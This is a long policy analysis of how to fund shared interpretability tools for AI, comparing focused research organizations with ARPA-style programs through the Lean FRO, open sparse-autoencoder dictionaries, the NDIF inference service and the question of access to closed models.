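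Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues presented the idea of focused research organizations (FROs) in the 2022 *Nature* article *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*. They suggested giving each FRO $20–100 million over about five years to work toward milestones chosen in advance, such as improving a measurement system's resolution tenfold or collecting a set amount of data. Convergent's FROs usually receive $20–50 million, which is toward the low end of that range.

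An interpretability FRO with $35 million, 20 employees and a five-year term would have $350,000 per employee each year, which would have to cover computing as well as salaries. Convergent's founders write in Issues in Science and Technology that FROs already must work hard to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid staff. AI engineers are probably among the hardest to hire.

*About Focused Research Organizations* lists several common kinds of proposal that Convergent turns away, including a lab that wants more money for its usual work, a startup idea that could attract investors, and 20 excellent researchers pursuing their own projects in the same building. Convergent also warns against working directly on the biggest problem in a field, because it wants FROs to build tools that help other people make progress. By these rules, an institute for completely reverse engineering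 language models would be a poor FRO. A team building software to record and edit the activations of many different models would be a better one, provided no existing group could do the job with a larger grant.

Rodriques and Marblestone wanted every FRO to have an end date so that it wouldn't drift from its purpose. A funder would normally renew it only if the extension was expected to be as valuable as the original investment. Convergent now tells each FRO to plan from the start for a permanent home. A foundation might take over the product, a government might support it as a public service, or a company might sell it. An interpretability FRO could, for example, leave its software to a foundation and its test models to a government testing body. Either way, someone has to start paying for them at about the time the original donors stop.

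### One team or several

An FRO and an ARPA-style program can have similar budgets and deadlines, but they organize the work very differently:

| | ARPA-style program | FRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Outside teams that stay at their universities and companies | Full-time employees of one new organization |
| Leader | A program manager at the funder | A chief executive who answers to a board and donors |
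| Approach | Several methods, often in competition | One main plan, which the team can revise |
| Testing | Often by a separate team | Mostly by the FRO and its users |
| Response to poor results | Manager drops a team or moves its money | Leaders change the plan, or the board and donors close the whole organization |
| End | Teams return to other work, and a user has to adopt the results | The FRO hands over its product or becomes a permanent organization |

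An ARPA-style program is the better choice when nobody knows which method will work, because its manager can fund several and drop the weak ones. An FRO director who had hired 20 specialists in SAEs would find it much harder to conclude that SAEs were the wrong method, since that might mean replacing most of the staff.

An FRO has an advantage when the method is reasonably clear but the parts have to fit together. The people who build an open dictionary, for example, all affect each other's work. Five contractors might each deliver a good part that doesn't work with the others. In its CLARA program, DARPA had to pay a separate team to build a shared library because of this problem.

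A funder could also use the two forms in sequence. Rodriques and Marblestone suggested that some FROs could be the second stage of a DARPA-like program. Competing teams would identify the best method, and an FRO would then turn it into a product that outsiders could use. They also thought a program manager might choose better FROs than a committee would, for much the same reasons DARPA gives its managers control over projects.

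Convergent originally copied DARPA's approach to milestones too, setting specific numerical targets for each stage. But its founders couldn't choose the right targets years in advance, because teams learned so much from early failures. They now advise each FRO to keep a fixed long-term aim and revise its near-term goals several times a year, with a few go/no-go points to check whether the project still makes sense.

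This flexibility is reasonable for a new technology, but it makes an FRO harder to judge from outside. A team that misses one target can replace it with another, and the FRO model doesn't include independent evaluators like TrojAI's. Convergent sits on FROs' boards and tries to hold the teams to their most important milestones, but it isn't a neutral judge because it also raises money for new FROs.

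### Convergent's portfolio

Convergent looks for promising projects, introduces their founders to donors, and helps run the organizations after they start, but it doesn't fund FROs itself. In *Get involved*, Convergent reports that it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders since 2021. A donor who gives at least $10 million can become the main backer of a new FRO. The founders of an FRO start with a plan and have to find a donor, unlike an ARPA program manager, who starts with a budget and looks for teams. An interpretability tool could therefore suit an FRO and still go unbuilt because no donor wanted to fund it.

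The portfolio had grown to about 15 organizations by 2026. Convergent Research's own list had ten that April, most of them in biology or brain research. Each entry included a short description of the FRO's goal but not whether the FRO was on schedule, had finished or had closed.

Some FROs have produced results that outsiders can check. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which works on proteomics (the large-scale measurement of proteins), has described methods that process nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. [C]Worthy builds open models for estimating how much carbon dioxide the ocean can remove from the air. It arranged for CarbonPlan, an established climate-data nonprofit, to help package and distribute the models, so it didn't have to build an audience from scratch. Forest Neurotech, since renamed Arbor Neuroscience, is developing brain devices that use ultrasound. It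 saved months of work by using a chip from Butterfly Network.

An FRO that failed would be at least as informative, but Convergent's founders don't name one in their 2025 account. They mention difficult changes of strategy and leadership without identifying the organizations. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork*, Marblestone says a small number of FROs have become new nonprofits, but he doesn't name them either. A funder who wanted to know why FROs close or change direction would have to ask Convergent privately. The Lean FRO is easier to study because it publishes its plans and a review of its first year.

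### The Lean FRO's starting point

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To prove that 3 is odd, for example, a user has to find a whole number k such that 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts k = 1 but rejects k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. A small program called the kernel checks the final proof. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system found the proof, as long as the kernel works correctly and the statement being proved is the intended one.

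Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research. In 2023, he and Sebastian Ullrich launched the Lean FRO to make it faster, easier to use and better documented, and to automate more of proof writing. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave $1,967,868 and explained in *Convergent Research* (2023) that academic structures and incentives were poorly suited to these tasks.

The FRO therefore didn't have to invent Lean or find its first users. By November 2021, more than 5,000 people had joined the community's online forum, according to the Lean FRO's history of the project. Volunteers had also built much of Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The closest equivalent in interpretability would be an FRO that took over a popular research tool and hired engineers to improve it. Lean's record is much weaker evidence for an FRO that would first have to discover a new method.

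The organization has stayed within the usual size for an FRO. It hired 11 people in its first year and had 20 engineers by May 2026, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. By then it had published 29 releases and accepted more than 8,500 code changes.

### Goals and missed deadlines

The FRO chose five measures of progress in its first roadmap. A year later, the Lean FRO reported these results:

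| Measure | Result after one year |
| --- | --- |
| Monthly active users | Up 49% |
| Packages, meaning software that others can add to Lean | Up 372% |
| Courses that use Lean | Up 89% |
| Time to check one million lines of code | No figure; the FRO planned to change the measure |
| Overhead factor | The FRO couldn't calculate it reliably |

The overhead factor is the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary mathematical writing. If a 10-line proof takes 200 lines in Lean, the factor is 20, and the FRO said it was often higher. Of the five measures, this is probably the closest to what a mathematician would want to know, but it varies too much between topics to give one dependable number. The FRO could count its users more easily than it could measure how much work it saved them. An interpretability FRO would have a similar problem if it could count downloads of a feature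 dictionary but not tell whether the dictionary had helped anyone understand a model.

Some of the growth in packages may have come from better counting. The FRO had been counting them with labels on GitHub, a code-hosting website, and planned to switch to a new registry that it launched during the year. The FRO also said that it should have responded faster to users' problems and that it still hadn't finished the reference manual.

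Its later plans make it possible to see which work ran late. The Lean FRO published a list of deliverables for August 2025 to July 2026, and the Lean FRO's next roadmap describes where several of them stood afterward:

| Planned by July 2026 | Position in the next roadmap |
| --- | --- |
| Near-final version of the standard library | Still fixing basic parts and adding missing ones |
| Tool that formats code automatically | Planned for release by February 2027 |
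| Faster storage of temporary data in compiled programs | Design first, with construction to start in early 2027 |
| Online workspace that needs no installation | In testing with outside users |
| Web pages and PDFs from the same source document | Working |

Delays like these are common in software, and the FRO delivered other important improvements. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the FRO cut the memory needed to open all of Mathlib from 6 to 3 gigabytes. But a delay to a public tool can also affect people outside the team building it. When the FRO announced the automatic formatter, a volunteer asked in *Discussion* (Rothgang, 2025) whether his community's work on a related tool had become a waste of time. Anyone who stopped such work in August 2025 was still waiting for the formatter a year later.

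The FRO has also shortened its planning period from a year to six months because AI is changing the field quickly. It decided not to build a debugger, though users kept asking for one, because it judged that AI agents were already very good at finding and fixing bugs. This flexibility is encouraging for interpretability, where a plan can become outdated within months. An FRO can keep the same general purpose for five years while changing what it builds, as long as its donors don't insist on the original plans.

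However, frequent improvements can break users' existing code. De Moura has promised that 2026 will be the last year of significant changes to the Lean language and standard library. An interpretability FRO would similarly have to choose between keeping up with new models and keeping its software compatible with researchers' old experiments.

### Who uses Lean

In May 2026, de Moura reported more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editing tools and 9,000 software projects that depend on Lean. Google DeepMind used Lean to build AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Amazon and Microsoft use it to check parts of their software. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions when n is greater than 2.

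The FRO's contribution to this growth is much harder to determine. AI companies became interested in Lean because it can automatically check a model's mathematical reasoning, and they might have adopted it without the FRO. As a rough comparison, the forum took about 45 months from its start in February 2018 to pass 5,000 members and another 34 months to pass 10,000, so average growth rose from roughly 110 to 150 members a month. But the FRO existed for only about 14 of those 34 months, and interest in AI was growing at the same time.

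The AI companies' use of Lean is still good evidence that a shared tool can become valuable in ways its funders didn't plan. Convergent's founders write in *Issues in Science and Technology* that they first valued Lean for helping mathematicians trust one another's proofs. Lean's kernel gives a clear yes or no, so a company can use it to score millions of attempted proofs. Most interpretability tools don't give such a clear result. An SAE, for example, gives a list of features, and someone still has to decide whether those features explain what the model did.

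### Maintenance after the term

A shared tool can need urgent expert attention long after its main parts are built. On July 25, 2026, someone published a supposed disproof in Lean of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Three days later, a user identified a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura submitted a fix the same day, and a test version including it was available on July 29, according to the security website Openwall (2026).

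The bug let a proof get past one of the kernel's checks. The Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* explains that such a proof could also get past Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but it had recently needed a fix for a different one. In response, the FRO planned to make independent checks a routine part of using Lean and to support more checkers.

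The kernel has only about 8,000 lines of code, but the repair depended on someone who understood them and had time that week. If the FRO had simply closed in June 2026, users would have had to rely on volunteers. An error in widely used interpretability software could be just as serious. If the software recorded activations from the wrong layer, for example, dozens of groups might publish false results before anyone noticed.

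The FRO doesn't plan to close in that way. According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2025), it must support itself by August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation. It is modeled on the foundations that support the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. Many companies depend on both and contribute to their upkeep.

A foundation would still need a steady income. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year, including overhead. Keeping all 20 would cost $5 million a year. An endowment that paid out 4% annually would have to contain

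$5 million ÷ 0.04 = $125 million

which is more than twice the top of Convergent's usual budget for an entire FRO. A maintenance team of five would need about $31 million. The real costs may differ, but the example shows why a funder can't treat maintenance as a small expense to arrange in the final year.

Lean has attracted donors who might provide this income. In July 2025, the investor Alex Gerko gave $5 million to the FRO and another $5 million for Mathlib, as Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports. Harmonic, an AI company that uses Lean to verify its model's answers, announced a gift of $300,000 in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, which would pay for roughly one engineer for a year on the same assumptions. In July 2026, Amazon promised long-term support and made the largest donation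 in the FRO's history. Amazon didn't announce the amount, but it was probably more than Gerko's $5 million.

In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, two Amazon executives say that customers and regulators find proofs easier to trust when they can inspect the tools behind them. Amazon also benefits from the libraries that other users write. A company may therefore pay for a public tool if it gains more from making the tool public than from keeping it private. AI companies could have a similar reason to fund public interpretability tools if regulators or large customers began asking them for evidence about their models' internals.

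Support from one large company could also reduce the foundation's independence. Amazon employs de Moura, the FRO's chief architect and one of its three board members. He says that no single company controls Lean, and outsiders can copy and modify the code if they dislike its direction, but they would find it harder to replace the engineers. An interpretability foundation that depended on one AI company would face a more serious conflict, because its tools might reveal problems in that company's models.

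### Judging a form with a short record

The existing FROs show that donors will fund them and that experienced scientists and engineers will join them. They also reveal practical problems, such as founders who have never managed a growing team. But most FROs are less than five years old, so few have had to finish their product, find it a permanent home and keep it useful without their original funding. Even the Lean FRO has two years left before it must support itself.

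Convergent and the FROs also wrote most of the accounts of their own work. Some of the facts, such as the number of Lean releases, are easy to verify, but others need an independent expert to check them. For example, Marblestone says that FROs have made proteomics 27 times more cost-effective, but a lab considering the method would want to know which samples and costs he meant. Rodriques is more cautious about FROs as a whole and calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

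FROs have no good comparison group. Convergent chooses projects that its reviewers and donors already find promising, and these might have done well with a different kind of funding. Researchers could compare FROs with teams that almost became FROs but lost a donor for reasons unrelated to the project, looking at whether those teams found other money and what they built. The results would be uncertain because there would be only a few such teams, but they would help distinguish the effect of the organization from the quality of the idea, as the study of ARPA-E's rejected applicants tried to do.

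### Government support

Governments are now adopting the model before this evidence exists. In late 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a pilot that would fund independent teams in AI and other areas. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as a "$10 to 50M per year initiative" and gives a program limit of $1 billion. The annual figure is probably per team, because a program that spent $50 million a year in total would take 20 years to reach the limit.

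On that reading, a lab at the top rate would receive as much in one year as a large Convergent FRO receives over its whole term. If labs lasted five years, $1 billion would pay for four at the top rate or 20 at the bottom. The larger awards could help with interpretability tools that need a lot of computing, such as dictionaries for very large models, but they would also make each mistake more expensive. NSF planned to require the labs to be independent of universities and companies, and asked for public comments by January 20, 2026.

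A related proposal from the Institute for Progress, X-Labs, would fund several kinds of organization through separate awards. X01 would support institutes that explore a broad problem, X02 would pay for specific products in the manner of an FRO, and X03 would fund groups like Convergent that find and launch such organizations. Leo Gao's goal of fully understanding neural networks would fit X01, since nobody can yet specify the finished product, while software or a set of test models would fit X02. The White House's AI Action Plan also recommended long-term agreements with FROs.

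The UK research agency ARIA worked with Convergent on an open call for FRO ideas, including ideas for using mathematics to make AI safer. They received nearly 100 applications and chose five founding teams for a six-month residency. One team proposed hardware to help govern AI systems. In April 2026, Convergent announced the first two FROs from the residency, Meridial, which maps connections in living brains, and Echo Labs, which works on ecological monitoring (Convergent Research, 2026). A separate government program has given initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape.

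ARIA's process is a useful model for an interpretability funder because a residency costs much less than an FRO. Teams get time to find out whether researchers want the proposed tool and who might maintain it, and the funder can reject most teams before paying for a staff of 20. The process also leaves a record of the teams that narrowly missed funding, so researchers could compare those teams' later work with that of the new FROs.

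## Who builds interpretability tools now

An FRO or an ARPA-style program for interpretability would enter a field that already has many shared tools. Companies have published thousands of SAEs for their own open-weight models. Nonprofits and individual researchers write the software for using them, and the US government funds a service that runs experiments on models too large for most universities. If the incentive argument is right, such tools should be scarce, so it needs checking against what researchers can download.

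### Open dictionaries

Training a single SAE takes modest resources. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that eight of Google's TPU v3 chips needed 45 milliseconds to process one batch of data for an SAE with 131,000 features. Each batch had 4,096 activation vectors, and the team trained SAEs of this size on 8 billion vectors, so each one took about

8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 × 0.045 ≈ 88,000 seconds

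or roughly a day. A university lab could manage that. But one SAE covers only one place in one layer, and a researcher who wants to follow a computation through a model needs SAEs throughout it.

Storing the activations is a bigger problem. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, each vector has about 3,600 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion vectors from one place in one layer fill about 115 terabytes. The team stored around 22,500 terabytes in all, because it wanted to train several SAEs on the same data and estimated that regenerating the activations would typically cost at least ten times as much as keeping them for 10 to 100 days. The whole project used more than 20% as much computation as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3.

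Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in August 2024. The SAEs cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Extra versions with different levels of sparsity bring the total above 2,000 SAEs. Anyone may copy and adapt them if they credit the source.

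Google DeepMind released a much larger successor in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times the earlier figure, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, renting that much storage would cost $2.2 million a month before any computing. An FRO of the usual size could probably afford one such release, but not one for every new family of models.

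McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list what the team trained for five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters and 188 layers between them. On every layer, the team trained SAEs at three places, in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity:

188 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,256

It also adapted each one to the chat version of the same model, which brings the count to 4,512. The real total is higher because the team trained additional SAEs on selected layers.

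Researchers who want circuits as well as features need a related tool, the transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of one block of the model's computation from the block's input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all the layers together, which lets researchers trace how a feature in an early layer affects later ones. Its parameter count grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a model with four times as many layers needs a transcoder about 16 times as large. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, probably because of the cost.

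Academic groups have built dictionaries too. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They cover four places in each of the model's 32 layers, with two sizes at each place. The team, from Fudan University and two other institutes in Shanghai, wanted to spare other groups from training the same SAEs again. The release fits the incentive argument poorly, but it did produce a paper, and the argument is mainly about the years of maintenance afterward.

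Alibaba's Qwen team then published SAEs for seven of its own models, the largest of which have 30 billion and 35 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 544 SAEs in 14 groups that cover every layer. When one model answered an English question partly in Chinese, the team found a highly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese from the answer. The team also used features during training to discourage language mixing and endless repetition. A company that already needs SAEs for such work can publish them with little extra effort, and doing so encourages outsiders to study its models.

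Outsiders have filled some of the gaps in the Qwen team's release of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team mostly covered base models, which haven't had chat training, and trained the SAEs on private text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models and uses public text, so other groups can repeat the work more closely.

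| Dictionary | Builder | Models covered | SAEs | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Over 2,000 | Private |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University and partners | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3: five sizes up to 27B | At least 4,512 | Private for base models |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven Qwen models up to 35B | 544 | Private |

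Researchers use these dictionaries. Google DeepMind lists work based on the first Gemma Scope that studied hallucinations, extracted secrets a model knew, and trained safer models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs from all four sets. It also notes that the Qwen team excluded unusually large activations from training without specifying the exact cutoff. An omission like this matters less to a company using its own SAEs than to someone trying to reproduce or compare them.

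### Software for using them

A researcher also needs software to run a model with a dictionary attached. Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom's TransformerLens provides versions of popular models with built-in points for reading and changing activations. Another library, SAELens, downloads and runs published SAEs. A download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries explains how to use SAELens, although the code comes from Bloom's repository and not from Google.

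Google also depends on an outside website, Neuronpedia, to display its features. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is the interactive demonstration, and the site also offers steering, data exports and a tool for tracing circuits. In 2025, Anthropic released open-source circuit-tracing software that participants in its fellowship program built with Decode Research, the nonprofit behind Neuronpedia. Outsiders can use the software to apply Anthropic's method, developed for Claude, to models whose parameters they can download.

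These products work together reasonably well without a central manager. A student can take a model and SAEs from Google, load them with SAELens, and look up the features on Neuronpedia. Interpretability researchers have informally achieved some of the compatibility that DARPA's CLARA program pays a separate team to provide. But the arrangement leaves Google's multi-petabyte project dependent on much smaller groups. If an update to a common software package broke SAELens, the SAEs would still be available, but many researchers would find them harder to use.

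### Running experiments on very large models

Published parameters are of little use to a researcher who can't run the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing them takes at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the experiment itself needs more memory. Ten labs with their own copies would need at least 110 processors, most of which would sit idle while researchers wrote code or studied results.

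The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern University, lets many researchers share one copy. They write experiments with NNsight, an open-source library from the same group. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with a small experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On NDIF, an experiment of this kind runs as follows:

1. The researcher gives the model the text "The truth is the" and writes code that sets three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10.
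2. NNsight doesn't run the code immediately. It records which activations to read or change, and in what order, in a file called an intervention graph.
3. The researcher's computer sends this file to NDIF, which forwards it to machines that already have the model loaded.
4. The machines run the model and make the changes at the specified points. If the model is too large for one machine, each machine handles a part of it.
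5. NDIF returns the values that the researcher asked to save. In this example, the model's next word changes from something like "truth" to something like "lie".

NNsight works with models written in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, so its developers don't need to rebuild each new model. A researcher can test code on a small model at home and then run it on a large one by changing a few words. TransformerLens and similar libraries tie an experiment more closely to a particular implementation of the model, which matters little for a small model but is a burden when the model runs on many machines.

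Much of the money comes from the US government. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern to create the service. According to federal award data in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the agreement runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and NSF had committed about $6.2 million by August 2025. The grant averages $2.25 million a year, enough for nine engineers at the $250,000 each assumed earlier. But it also has to cover a national training program developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

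The grant probably understates the cost, because NDIF uses computers that NSF supports separately. NDIF's *The Fabric* says the service runs on the Delta system at the University of Illinois, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* adds that it draws on the National AI Research Resource, a government program that gives researchers computing access. NNsight is available worldwide, but only researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the NSF-funded machines.

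NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports use by more than 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 research citations. Citations can overstate use, since a paper can cite NNsight without running anything on NDIF. A count of outside groups that run experiments every month would be more informative. Even so, NDIF is probably the best counterexample to the claim that shared interpretability tools need a new kind of organization, because a university built it with a fairly large but otherwise familiar kind of government award.

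### The smaller suppliers

Several organizations contribute tools but get their money from donations or other work. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, releases open models that interpretability researchers can study, including GPT-J, which NDIF hosts. Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds AI-based tools that describe what happens inside models. It contracts with AI companies and governments to look for security risks and unexpected behavior in their systems.

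Goodfire is a startup that develops interpretability methods and applies them with partners such as biomedical organizations. It has also published SAEs for some large open-weight models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though only for single layers. A company like Goodfire weakens the claim that interpretability tools can't make money, but it doesn't show that *shared* tools can, because customers may be paying for the company's expertise or private methods.

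Transluce and Goodfire work for clients, which gives them a good reason to keep their own tools up to date. They have less reason to maintain a public version for people who don't pay, especially if clients want something different. An outside funder could pay to maintain the public version without starting a new institution, for example by funding two engineers to document a tool and answer users' questions.

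### Large open models

The largest model in the four dictionaries above has 35 billion parameters, while NDIF offers one with 405 billion. The difficulty of covering such a model is easy to estimate. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each activation vector has 16,384 numbers. Storing 8 billion vectors from one place in every layer, at four bytes per number, would take

126 × 8,000,000,000 × 16,384 × 4 bytes ≈ 66 petabytes

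That is more than half the storage for all of Gemma Scope 2, and it would cover only one place per layer. Storing each number in two bytes, as He and colleagues did for Llama, would halve the total. A team could instead generate the activations as needed, which saves space but requires more computing each time the team changes the SAE's settings.

It isn't clear how many researchers would use the result. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each one studied. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on the MMLU test, where guessing would score 25%. Much better open models were available for part of that period. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering difficulties kept people from using them. If so, easier access would increase demand.

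But some researchers may prefer small models because experiments finish quickly and the results are easier to understand. For example, Leo Gao's plan to fully explain small, sparsely connected models doesn't depend on a dictionary for Llama 405B. The survey also predates most use of NDIF. A funder could get better evidence by checking how often NDIF's users choose the largest models now that they don't have to host them. If most experiments still used small models, a full dictionary for a very large one would be hard to justify.

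Government funders may struggle to pay for work at this scale. FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, then head of NSF's computing directorate, said in January 2026 that the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest-end capabilities. She wanted researchers to have broad access one level down, close enough to the top that a promising idea could still move up. NDIF fits this strategy well because sharing one copy of a model is much cheaper than training hundreds of SAEs on it. It would therefore be easier for a public program to support experiments on large models than to produce complete dictionaries for them.

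### Closed models

Outsiders have much less access to the most capable commercial models. A researcher who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the commercial services can send text and read the answer but can't observe or change the activations. Google DeepMind's open dictionaries work on Gemma but not on Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained SAEs with millions of features on their own closed models, so they have the relevant tools.

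Bau, McGrath and colleagues argued in a 2025 submission to the US government, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, that limited access to US models was pushing research toward Chinese systems. They wrote that work on the internals of reasoning models focused on DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI didn't let outsiders inspect its own models, which they considered better. They also described Meta as the only major US company that released large models openly. OpenAI has since released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, which NDIF now hosts. But a 20-billion-parameter model isn't a substitute for access to the systems most people use.

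Bau and colleagues proposed that companies adopt NDIF's approach. Each company would keep its model's parameters on its own machines, and researchers would send their experiments to the model. The company could monitor the experiments and limit how much data anyone downloaded, which would make the model harder to copy. A related proposal, *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, describes this as a compromise between closed models, which concentrate power in a few companies, and fully open ones, whose makers may not be accountable for harm.

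A download limit would affect some tools much more than others. Training a linear probe on 1,000 examples with a model the size of Gemma 2 9B would take only about 14 megabytes of activations, while training an SAE for one place in one layer might take 115 terabytes. No company worried about copying would let an outsider download that much. The researcher would have to train the SAE on the company's machines, and somebody would have to pay for the computing. NDIF-style access would therefore suit the pragmatic researchers' simpler methods sooner than it would suit training SAEs.

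Companies may still refuse to give outside researchers internal access. It could reveal trade secrets even if nobody copied the parameters, and it might produce embarrassing findings about a product. It would take engineers away from other work. Supporters can reply that a company might prefer supervised access to publishing its parameters, and that findings about a model's internals are more credible if someone outside the company can check them. The technology for such access largely exists, so the main obstacle is getting companies to agree.

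The proposal's sponsors had something to gain. Bau directs NDIF, and the submission asked for sustained government funding for it. McGrath co-founded Goodfire and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, and both organizations would have more to study if companies opened their models. A funder could accept their description of the access problem, which is easy to verify, without accepting their much more speculative claim that interpretability will decide which country leads in AI.

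Neither an FRO nor an ARPA-style program can get access to closed models with money alone. A program manager might negotiate access for several teams at once, which would be easier for a company than dealing with each team separately. An FRO could build a secure system that companies trusted. Both would be wise to get a written commitment from at least one company before spending much, since a tool for closed models has no users until a company grants access to one.

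### Who pays for upkeep

NDIF's current agreement ends in April 2028, and the service can't continue for long without money for staff and machines. A dictionary's files need little maintenance after publication, but somebody has to pay for a new set when researchers move to newer models. The software needs regular work to keep up with new models and other software, but this costs less than running the service.

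NSF would be the obvious source of further support for NDIF, but the agency has become less secure. It lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop, and a reorganization placed the office that funds NDIF in a larger group with other research infrastructure. Zegura also said that staff turnover and rapid technical change can cause trouble for long partnerships. NDIF's managers would therefore be wise to look for other funding well before 2028, as the Lean FRO has done. AI companies are possible donors, but depending on them might make it harder for NDIF to press them for access.

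Google DeepMind can pay for new dictionaries but has little obligation to continue. Gemma Scope 2 came out in the same month that Neel Nanda's team explained why it had cut back its SAE research. The company may still release another set, because the team now has experience and a working system for producing one. Or it may decide that probes and other cheap methods are enough for its own needs. Researchers outside the company would have no say in that decision.

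### Adequate supply or irregular supply

The current tools can be used to argue for or against creating a new organization. An optimist would point out that the field got Gemma Scope, NNsight and Neuronpedia without setting up an FRO. The largest set of SAEs has grown from over 2,000 to at least 4,512 in 16 months, and companies in two countries now publish such sets. A new program might repeat this work more slowly. It might also discourage companies from publishing tools they would otherwise have released at their own expense.

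A skeptic would reply that the supply depends on very few decisions. Of the roughly 7,300 SAEs in the four sets above, one team at Google DeepMind trained about 6,500, or 89%. This count exaggerates the concentration somewhat, because many of those SAEs are variants for the same layer, but the field would still have far fewer SAEs without that team. Companies also naturally choose to train SAEs on their own models. An outside researcher who wants an SAE for a particular model may have to wait for its maker to become interested in SAEs.

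The dictionaries are also hard to compare. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for deception in a Gemma model but not in a Qwen model of similar size. The models may differ, or the Qwen SAE may have missed the feature because its size, sparsity or training text was different. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train matching SAEs on both models. No single company has much reason to do this careful, repetitive engineering, but an FRO or a well-funded university center could do it well.

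On balance, only some shared interpretability tools appear to be neglected. Basic software and dictionaries for models with up to about 30 billion parameters are in good supply, and funding more of them would probably add little. There is a stronger case for funding matched sets of dictionaries across several model families, and for maintaining software that no company controls. This work needs perhaps five or ten engineers and a steady budget, so a grant to an existing group could be a better first step than a new institution. Complete dictionaries for the largest open models would require at least an FRO's budget, and a funder should want evidence that researchers would use them before paying for one.

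## Can interpretability tools be given measurable milestones?

ARPA-style programs and FROs both need a product that someone can describe before the work starts. A program manager turns the description into go/no-go milestones, and an FRO's founders turn it into a budget and a release schedule. The metrics used to track progress in either model should improve only when the tool becomes more useful. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how close dictionaries, testbeds and software come to meeting this condition.

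### The SAE training objective

Every SAE already has a score, the loss L that its training minimizes. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard version, which is equivalent to

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

As before, x is the model's activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's approximation of it, f₁ to fₘ are the strengths of the SAE's m features, and λ sets the weight of those strengths relative to the reconstruction error.

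If the error is (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), the strengths are 2, 1 and 3, and λ is 0.01, then L = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Training also keeps each feature's direction at length 1. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

A low loss doesn't guarantee sensible features. Suppose a model represents "mammal" as (1, 0) and "pig" as (0, 1), so that a text about a pig, which is also a mammal, has the vector (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

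| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First feature | Mammal: (1, 0) | Mammal, except pigs: (1, 0) |
| Second feature | Pig: (0, 1) | Pig: (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths for the pig text | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |

Training favors B because it has the lower loss, but anyone who used B's first feature to find texts about mammals would miss the ones about pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might work on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%.

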